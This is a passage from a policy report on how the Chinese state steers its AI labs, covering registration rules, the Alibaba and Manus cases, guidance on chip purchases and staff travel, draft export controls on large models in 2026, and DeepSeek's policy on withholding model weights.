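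By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services under these rules. The rules apply to labs regardless of ownership, and no other instrument of the Chinese state reaches so many labs so routinely. But their scope is narrow. They exempt research and services not open to the public in mainland China, so a lab can train a model, use it internally and sell it abroad without passing the test. The filing system lets the state keep a chatbot off the Chinese market and shape what it tells Chinese users, but gives officials no say in what a lab builds next.

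### What defiance cost Alibaba

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, was 12 days from a listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong that would have raised more than $34 billion, a world record. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

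The regulators had reasons apart from the speech. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks bore most of the losses if borrowers didn't pay. But officials knew this when they approved the listing weeks earlier, and the speech is the most likely explanation for their abrupt change of course.

In December 2020 the market regulator opened an investigation into Alibaba, which owned a third of Ant. In April 2021 the regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), equal to 4% of its domestic sales in 2019, for forcing merchants not to sell on rival sites. Alibaba accepted the fine and did not sue. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, cutting his share of the votes from more than 50% to about 6%, and that July regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries another 7.1 billion yuan.

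Alibaba lost more in market value than it paid in fines. By October 2022 its market value had fallen by about three-quarters in two years, although pandemic lockdowns, new competitors and the threat of expulsion from the New York Stock Exchange explain some of the fall. Its 2023 restructuring is harder to attribute to the state. In March the company announced that it would split into six business groups, which some investors saw as a way to look less threatening to Beijing. In November it cancelled the planned spin-off of its cloud business, citing American restrictions on chips.

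Regulators did all this with ordinary powers over share listings, competition and finance, without needing a golden share, a Party committee or the intelligence law. But every step only restrained or punished, and nobody forced Alibaba to build a product it did not want. The state later relented. In February 2025 Ma sat in the front row when President Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, and Liang Wenfeng was among the guests.

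### Does ownership matter?

The law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that a large Chinese company's ownership reveals little about how far the state controls it. Both private and state-owned companies do well by staying close to officials, receiving subsidies and serving the state's policy goals. Milhaupt and Zheng found that the founders or controllers of 95 of the 100 largest private firms had belonged to political bodies such as people's congresses. Managers of state-owned companies, on the other hand, often escape the state's control.

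The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai think the relationship has changed since then. In what they call party-state capitalism, the Party's own security has replaced economic growth as the main purpose of intervention. They point to the spread of Party organisations in private firms, state funds' purchases of minority stakes, and pressure on companies to show political loyalty. The national AI fund's tiny holding in DeepSeek fits their account, because a state that wanted a financial return would have bought more and had less reason to ask for a vote.

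Others doubt that "the state" acts as one. In the 1980s, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described how ministries and provinces bargained over policy and blocked each other, a system scholars came to call fragmented authoritarianism. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that the regulation of technology companies moves in a cycle, in which agencies are lax until the top leadership signals displeasure, then compete to be severe, and ease off when the economic damage becomes obvious. The generative AI rules show some of this bargaining between agencies. The CAC's first draft, in April 2023, required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final text, which the planning, science and industry ministries also signed, required only effective measures to improve accuracy.

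These accounts are more compatible than they seem because they describe different conditions. Zhang's cycle and the Alibaba case suggest that agencies act separately while the leadership is focused elsewhere, and follow its direction once it turns to the issue. A lab may therefore operate freely for years and lose that freedom within ten days. Ownership would matter mostly while the leadership is focused elsewhere, when a local government fund can ask Zhipu to open an office in its city but no one can ask this of DeepSeek.

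### Rivalry among the labs

The labs behave like competitors. After DeepSeek launched a very cheap model in May 2024, Zhipu and ByteDance cut their prices, and Alibaba reduced the price of one model by 97%. DeepSeek and Moonshot released rival reasoning models on the same day in January 2025. Alibaba responded nine days later, on the first day of the lunar new year, with a model it advertised as better than DeepSeek's.

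The companies also disagree about what to build. According to Jiang, Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making models more intelligent. 虎嗅网 notes that DeepSeek has stayed out of video generation. Zhipu offers video, voice and coding models and sells to institutions. Alibaba gives many models away and earns money when customers run them on its cloud. Beijing would be unlikely to fund so much duplication if it were planning the industry in detail.

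Commercial rivalry is weak evidence of political independence, since a government may prefer companies to compete as long as they comply when it matters. A lab doing something the state disliked would be better evidence, and such a case emerged in September 2026.

On 10 September Anthropic reported that seven Chinese companies had used fraudulent accounts to send requests to its Claude models and collect the answers, often to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. The total was about 190 million exchanges (Stan, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, 2026). Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million, Moonshot for about 23 million, DeepSeek for 12.1 million in 14 days, and Zhipu for 3.4 million. Anthropic also said that some of the companies had forwarded their own users' questions to Claude without telling those users, so a Chinese user of Moonshot's chatbot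 might have unknowingly sent documents to an American company.

The CAC summoned all seven companies and soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. CAC staff visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees. The Russian state news agency Sputnik, relaying Western reports, said officials feared that the queries had exposed sensitive data from the military, the police and Chinese businesses. The CAC had not decided on any penalty by 22 September, and neither company had commented.

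If Anthropic's account is right, two of China's most prominent labs took a risk with Chinese data that security officials would probably not have approved. The regulator apparently learned of it from an American company's public report, which suggests that neither Party branches nor the filing system had kept it well informed about what the labs were doing. US law enforcement and intelligence agencies had said on 8 September that Beijing may have known about the distillation. This is compatible with the regulator's apparent ignorance, since officials might have welcomed the copying of American models without knowing that users' questions were going abroad.

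The response shows how quickly the state can act once it notices a problem. Within 12 days the CAC had called in seven companies with entirely different shareholders, from a start-up to a phone maker, without needing a court order. It pursued the two companies whose users' data Anthropic had described in most detail, rather than the company with the most traffic or the one with the most state investors.

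## Chinese orders on chip purchases, staff travel and the sale of Manus

Chinese officials often instruct companies without issuing a rule. They summon or telephone executives and tell them what the government would like, a practice that Chinese bankers call "window guidance". Such guidance sets no fine for disobedience and gives a company no document to challenge in court. After what happened to Alibaba in 2020, few executives would need a stated penalty to make them comply. Since 2025 officials have used private guidance to influence which chips the labs buy and which of their staff go abroad. When Meta bought Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, officials issued a formal, public order. The details of the private guidance are less certain because they come mainly from journalists' unnamed sources.

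### Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market

Most labs train their models on chips from Nvidia, an American company. The US government bars Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, so the company designed a weaker one, the H20, for Chinese customers. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July.

On 31 July 2025 the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the CAC said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features and that American experts considered remote-shutdown technology mature. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

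In the weeks after the public summons, officials privately sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, and to cancel their orders. Several companies had expected to buy tens of thousands of these chips.

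Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but Nvidia's accounts are consistent with them. The company sold about $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. Beijing was one cause of the drop, along with slow American export licensing and improving Chinese chips. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition for large orders that never arrived.

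### Rationing the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip, the H200. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Chinese customs officers were told that same month to block the chip, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026). Chinese officials also told companies to limit their Nvidia purchases to their overseas operations. But the US required chips licensed for China to stay in China, so a company could not satisfy both governments.

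Accounts of the following months conflict. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in April 2026 that Beijing had approved H200 purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese firms. But the US commerce secretary said that same month that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China, and Kress repeated this in May. The accounts could both be right if one part of the Chinese government approved the purchases in principle while customs kept the chips out.

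Beijing relented in July, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. This account, reported in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), comes from two unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Zafar (2026) noted in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* that the total might be under 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested. A single large data centre can use 400,000 of Nvidia's newer processors. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?* thought Beijing wanted to temporarily ease a shortage of training capacity without giving up on self-sufficiency.

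The first Nvidia H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under individual import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Those chips were supposed to go to Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's acting head, said the company no longer intended to sell H200s to China, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026).

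Rationing chips probably gives officials more leverage over a lab than banning them does. A company that has to apply for chips must tell the state what it plans to train, and it has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who approve its next batch. A ban treats every lab alike, so no lab has an allocation to lose.

### Huawei chips and training abroad

Officials also want the labs to buy Chinese chips, above all Huawei's Ascend series. They can order state bodies to do so. Jordamøn reports that Shanghai and other cities require state-owned data centres to get more than half their chips from Chinese makers. In November 2025 Reuters reported, again citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips.

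Officials have relied more on persuasion with private labs. In the best-known case, they encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips after it released R1 in January 2025, three people told the Financial Times. The training runs kept failing, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model to answer users' questions), which is technically easier. The company seems to have been willing to use Huawei's chips for training, but officials could not make them work, and insisting on them would have left China without a competitive model.

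Huawei's chips have since improved. One of them, the Ascend 950PR, handles inference for DeepSeek's V4 model, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have placed bulk orders for Ascend chips that pushed prices up by about 20%, according to Jordamøn. These orders don't clearly show that the companies were obeying Beijing. Washington had banned, allowed and restricted the same products within a year, so the companies would have wanted a Chinese supplier even without being asked. Supply also limits how far officials can push companies to buy Chinese chips. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, though it aimed to make 750,000 of the 950PR alone in 2026.

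Meanwhile the labs kept using Nvidia's chips in other countries. The House committee cites press reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres, and that ByteDance arranged for a cloud company, Aolani, to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's advanced B200 chips in Malaysia at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. American export rules did not forbid this, because they restricted where chips could be shipped but not who could rent them.

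If Jordamøn is right, officials themselves steered Nvidia purchases toward overseas operations, so this was not defiance of Beijing. The arrangement served both sides, since Huawei got more customers at home and the labs could still train on the best hardware they could find.

In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with illegally exporting restricted AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars, in at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. The committee also accuses DeepSeek of training on restricted chips. It wants tighter controls and has an interest in exaggerating evasion, but the criminal cases suggest that a black market exists. A lab that bought such chips would be breaking American law and, depending on the chip and the date, might also be ignoring Chinese guidance.

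In November 2026, a new US rule closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips abroad, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise American computing power in 2027 from six times China's total to twelve times.

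Compliance has so far been a fairly easy test of the labs' obedience, because they could follow Beijing's guidance on imports and still use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. If they lose access to those data centres and officials still discourage American chips at home, obeying will mean training worse models than their competitors.

### Travel by AI staff

Limits on travel began as advice. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. That March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand their passports to High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owned the lab. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent*, a less reliable source that relays Bloomberg's reporting, dates the informal holding of some executives' passports to December 2025. It is unclear from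 these accounts whether High-Flyer acted on government instructions. It may also have wanted to keep its best engineers away from foreign recruiters.

By May 2026, Chinese government agencies had begun to require people in advanced AI work at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies to get approval before any trip abroad, according to Bloomberg's sources (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). The limits apply to people the agencies consider strategically important. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). China has long imposed similar controls on researchers in sensitive fields and on executives of state-owned companies. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes the new limits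 as extending those controls to founders, researchers and executives in private firms.

According to the Ukrainian news site Internetua, Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies now also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. Two of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that agencies had already informed several specialists of the requirement. The government reportedly plans to add more names to its list.

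Officials have published neither the list nor the criteria for being on it, but China's Exit and Entry Administration Law lets government departments stop citizens from leaving the country if they might endanger national security or interests. Rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, also restrict sending technical staff abroad in connection with exports that China prohibits. Border police could therefore have a formal reason to turn back an engineer who ignored the guidance.

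No lab is known to have objected. A lab would gain little by objecting, because the travel restriction applies to people rather than the company's products, and officials can enforce it at the airport without the employer's help. The limits on families make it even harder to leave for good, because an executive who travels alone to a conference is much more likely to come home.

The policy could also backfire. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious young researchers may now leave before they become important enough to restrict.

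### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as researching markets or writing software. Its maker built it largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and was never a frontier lab. But the case shows what can happen to a Chinese AI company that tries to leave China.

The company behind Manus began as Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. Its founders set up a Singapore company around 2023, released Manus in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. That summer they moved the headquarters and most of the Chinese staff to Singapore. According to GDN Online, the move helped the company avoid both American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad. On 29 December 2025 Manus announced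 that it was joining Meta. Neither side disclosed the price, which the press put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* sets out the whole sequence.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded within days, saying on 8 January 2026 that it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports, data transfers and overseas investment. In March two Manus executives also faced a travel restriction. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* says the authorities barred the co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from leaving China. Chambers, citing the Wall Street Journal, says they were advised not to leave but were not formally banned from doing so. The ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

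On 27 April an office of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to cancel it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The decision was a single sentence and gave no reasons, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). It was the first time China had undone a completed deal under its 2021 rules on security reviews of foreign investment.

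Officials probably chose these security measures because no other law met their needs. Rules on technology exports and data transfers do not let regulators reverse a change of ownership. The export catalogue then in force also did not list large language models or AI agents, a gap officials addressed later in 2026. China's competition regulator could have reviewed the merger, but the review would have been slow and the regulator would have had to publish its reasoning. The security measures cover "important information technology" without defining it, and their Article 12 lets officials order the parties to restore the situation that existed before the investment. Under Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law, nobody can appeal the decision or challenge it in court.

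These measures cover foreign investment in China, but Meta had bought a company in Singapore. Chambers plausibly reconstructs how officials applied them anyway. The law includes "indirect" investment, and the decision referred to the Manus "project" rather than to a particular company. Engineers in Beijing had developed the early version, and Xiao still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. On this view, the product, the technology and the team stayed the same when the registered address changed, so Meta had indirectly taken control of a Chinese project. *The Meta-Manus deal*, a Beijing lawyer's analysis (Zhou 2026), calls this principle substance over form. The reasoning may be right, but because the decision gives no explanation and no court can review it, founders cannot tell how many ties to China would bring a sale under these measures.

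### Why moving to Singapore did not help

Singapore's trade minister, Gan Kim Yong, told parliament that a foreign state cannot enforce its laws on Singapore's territory without consent (Gan, in *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach*). Another minister said in July that China's intervention had broken no local law (Caixin Global, *Singapore Says China Didn't Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal*, 2026). The Chinese government did not have to enforce its laws in Singapore, because it could put pressure on the people and companies involved without sending anyone there.

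Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) lists what China can still use against a company that has left the country: the buyer's business in China, the founders' personal and family ties there, and any employees, data or customers that remain. Most of these applied to Manus. Its co-founders were in China when the authorities told them not to leave. Meta's services are blocked in China, but Chinese companies that advertise on them to reach foreign customers supplied about $18 billion of Meta's revenue in 2024, roughly nine times the price of Manus.

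Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", but it did not fight the order. Semafor's *Singapore washing isn't over. Manus may have just done it wrong* suggested that Meta did not want to risk its Chinese revenue. By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing links with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). Manus resumed independent operation under its founders on 1 September. Market sources told Caixin that Manus's earlier shareholders, including Tencent, ZhenFund and Sequoia China, bought it back for $2 billion (*Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*, 2026). Manus had also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

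The Manus order was mainly a restraint, meant to prevent foreign ownership of the company. But because the deal had already closed, complying took months of work. Meta had to separate systems and staff that it had begun to integrate, and Manus had to delete some of its users' data. Officials could compel this much work because the order didn't require anyone to build anything for the state. They only had to check who owned Manus and whether the two businesses had separated.

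Some companies may still be able to leave China. Morgan Lewis argues that China's ability to enforce such an order depends on how many ties to China remain, so it would be much harder to enforce one against founders who have no family there and sold to a buyer with no Chinese revenue. Semafor suggests that Manus may simply have handled its move badly. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, denies that the decision forbids AI companies to go abroad.

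Leaving China would be far harder for a frontier lab than it was for Manus, which had 105 employees by the end of 2025 and rented the models it depended on. DeepSeek or Moonshot would have to move a large research team, and its most valuable members may now need the government's permission to travel abroad.

### American investment

Beijing has also turned its attention to the investment that funds such moves. In April 2026, the month of the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that regulators including the NDRC planned to stop leading AI companies from accepting American capital without government approval. The NDRC's spokesman, Li Chao, later told reporters that "we have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment" (Deng, in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'*). Li's on-the-record denial deserves more weight than an anonymously sourced report,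 but it does not quite contradict this one, because requiring companies to seek approval is different from requiring them to refuse investment, even if the government never grants approval.

There are other signs of tighter control. Bloomberg's September report on travel described limits on American investment in sensitive companies as one consequence of the Manus affair. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) reports that China's securities regulator has also become stricter about "red chip" structures, in which an offshore company owns a Chinese business and sells shares to foreigners.

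Since January 2025, US rules have also prohibited some American investments in Chinese AI and required investors to report others. The rules encouraged start-ups to move abroad, as Manus did, to keep their American backers. Moving abroad is now risky, so a lab that needs billions of yuan will have to raise more of it in China, partly from state investors, as DeepSeek did in October.

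## China's export controls on AI models, 2026

The Manus order of April 2026 stopped one sale, but by June Chinese officials were discussing rules that could cover every leading lab. The Ministry of Commerce led closed-door talks, which also involved the state planning agency, about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu were among the companies consulted, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Reuters reported the talks on 7 July, and the possible limits extended to unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

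Officials said they could go beyond export licences by making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak a Chinese company's model technology, and by restricting funding for AI start-ups, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). Gradient Flow describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, but notes that one proposal came from a roundtable of legal scholars and had no official standing.

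The talks began in the month that Washington put export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking abilities. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, treats the Chinese plan as a mirror of the American one. But Beijing also had a domestic reason for its plan, because anyone who downloads a model that is good at finding software flaws can use it to attack Chinese networks. RANE reports that Zhipu's GLM 5.2 was almost as good at this as Anthropic's Mythos. According to the Trivium China Podcast, from a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, Beijing was trying to balance competitive models, security risks and control.

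### The catalogue and the sale of TikTok

The ministry used a long-standing list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. No company may export a technology on the prohibited list. To export a restricted technology, a company must apply twice under China's Technology Import and Export Regulations. It first applies before starting substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer, and officials have 30 working days to decide. After signing a contract, it applies for the export licence, which takes up to 15 more working days. Exporting without a licence can lead to fines or prosecution.

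The catalogue had already affected ByteDance's plans. In August 2020 President Trump ordered the company to sell TikTok's American business. On 28 August, while American companies were bidding, the commerce and science ministries added technology that recommends content by analysing users' data to the restricted list, with immediate effect. The ministries did not name ByteDance, but the new entry plainly covered TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Xinhua that ByteDance should consider whether to suspend its talks, and ByteDance promised to comply with the new rules.

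TikTok's 2020 sale fell through, partly because American courts blocked Trump's measures and he then lost the election. China's export restriction stayed in force after he left office. Beijing had imposed it by changing a general export-control list, which gave it a say in a sale taking place under American law. When TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in January 2026, ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm and licensed it to the new company.

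### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Twenty-three of the 40 technologies in Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 are in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

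The additions were only a draft, but the announcement also created a duty that applied from the day it appeared. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register with the commerce ministry. Exports that had begun but were not complete also count. The duty arises in four situations:

1. A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling the intellectual property.
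2. It licenses Chinese technology for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity.
4. The ministry tells the company to register.

A sale like that of Manus would fall under the third heading if the company's technology were on the list. The fourth heading lets officials extend the duty to cases that the first three do not cover.

Exporters use the registration form to identify themselves, the recipient, the destination country, the technology's intended use and the value of the deal. They decide whether their technology is on the list. The announcement does not make registration conditional on approval and specifies no penalty for failing to register. Even so, the ministry learns of deals early enough to object to them.

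### Which models the draft restricts or bans

The draft restricts any large model that took at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) emphasized the parameter threshold most, while DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) emphasized the ranking. The Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule used the same 10²⁶ threshold for American models but exempted published weights.

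The tests catch different models. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed for training as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Many of the largest Chinese models activate only a small share of their parameters for each token, which makes them cheaper to train and run. Take an invented model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes about

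6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

less than a tenth of the threshold. Only its total size would bring it under the draft, unless it also ranked in the top ten. A lab could stay just below 2 trillion parameters, but if the smaller model were good enough, its ranking would make it restricted anyway.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). It therefore passes at least two of the tests. But Moonshot has already published the weights, and the draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers.

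The ranking test is the least predictable of the three. A lab knows how many parameters its model has, but whether the model ranks in the top ten depends on what competitors release. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, so a model might also become easier to export as it ages.

The bans depend on a system's training data or its purpose. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) describes two of the bans. One covers large models that are trained on China's "core data" and then used to provide services. The Data Security Law defines core data as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests. The other covers high-performance agents made specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

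A lab that trains a model on core data from a government customer could thus lose the right to export that model, even if it has other uses. Companies such as Zhipu that serve both public bodies and foreign customers would have a strong reason to train separate models for each.

The draft also bans the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restricts AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists voiceprint recognition and designs for some advanced AI chips among the other restricted items. The two hacking entries could cause problems for a general-purpose lab, because a model that writes good software can usually find flaws in it and often write malicious code. The ministry says that most entries have specific technical thresholds, but in its public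 explanation it does not say when a general model would count as one of these technologies.

### Three ways of taking one model abroad

The ministry's spokesperson explained on the day of the announcement how the rules would apply to companies doing business abroad (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The basic test is whether a restricted technology leaves China. Suppose a lab in Hangzhou has trained a 2.5-trillion-parameter model without core data. It wants to publish the weights, sell access online, and install the model on a bank's servers in Brazil.

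| Step | While the draft is pending | Once the catalogue takes effect | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Probably register | Automatic licence | Who the recipient is when anyone can download the files |
| Sell access online | Nothing, if the model runs in China | Nothing, if the model runs in China | How officials would treat servers rented abroad |
| Install it at the Brazilian bank | Register | Ordinary licence | Whether publishing the weights first removes the need |

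Publishing a model's weights is an export because it makes them available to people abroad. But the ministry wants to encourage open-source releases, so they would receive automatic licences, which Xinhua reports would allow export almost as soon as the company files. Automatic licences would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources, as well as computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. The pending registration duty is poorly suited to publication because the form has fields for a recipient, a country and a price, and a free download has none of these in the ordinary sense.

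Selling access to a model is easier because the weights stay in China. Foreign customers send questions through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to the model, and the draft does not control the answers they receive. But a lab that wants faster service in South America may put a copy of the model on servers there, which takes the weights across the border. The ministry offers an automatic licence for a lab's "own cloud" abroad, where it considers the risk relatively controllable. It does not say whether computers rented from Amazon would count.

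The spokesperson said that the online-access exemption covers restricted models but did not mention prohibited ones. A lab with a model trained on core data therefore cannot safely assume that it may sell foreigners online access.

The ministry most clearly wants to review the Brazilian installation, because the bank would hold the weights on machines the lab does not control. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) likewise lists local deployment abroad as something the government can restrict. A small version that runs on a customer's own phone or laptop would be exempt, but the spokesperson did not say how small it must be.

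Whether the lab publishes the weights before or after it installs the model for the bank may matter more than any of these details. Once the weights are public, the bank can download them without anyone's permission, so requiring a licence for the lab to install the same files would serve little purpose. The draft excludes technology that is "already" public, which could mean public at the time of export or only public when the catalogue takes effect. On the first reading, the lab could install the model anywhere without a licence once it had published the weights. It would still need a licence to give the bank anything unpublished, such as a specially trained version or its training software.

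The ministry's explanation does not cover models trained abroad. Alibaba has reportedly trained Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres, so the finished weights might never have been in China. The lab presumably sent its code and methods abroad to train them, and officials could treat that as the export. If the lab ran the data centre itself, it might get an automatic licence for this.

### Registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax

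DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that their registrations covered releasing models openly and licensing them for overseas use. This is the best evidence that labs are treating open release as something they must register.

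Two labs complied quickly with the registration duty even though it had no stated penalty, but this does not show that either company had to change its plans. Foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, and registering mainly required the company to tell the ministry what it was exporting. Yuyuan Tantian may have publicised the registrations to reassure foreign customers, since it also stressed that the proposed restrictions would not affect online access. Other labs would also have learned from the news what officials expected of them.

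The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, so it did not end when comments closed on 15 November. The ministry set no date for the final catalogue when it opened the draft for comment.

### DeepSeek's conditions for withholding a model

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on when it would keep a model's weights private. The company said it remained committed to open weights, but approval to offer a model on its website no longer includes approval to release the weights. DeepSeek now assesses the two separately because it can put filters around a model that runs on its own servers, but those filters are not part of the weights.

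The policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control. For each one, 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes how DeepSeek compares a new model with its competitors and assigns it a level:

- At L1 the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release it after ordinary checks.
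- At L2 it matches or beats that model but falls short of the frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to certain red lines, reduce the risks, test it without the filters and consider releasing it in stages.
- At L3 it matches or beats the frontier models. DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless the analysis finds a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve publication at L2 or above, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Its members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, though it can invite outside experts. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that the policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. Outsiders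 would therefore find it hard to tell whether the company had followed its policy.

Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, and relied on copies that other people had saved. It gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or may have been correcting the text.

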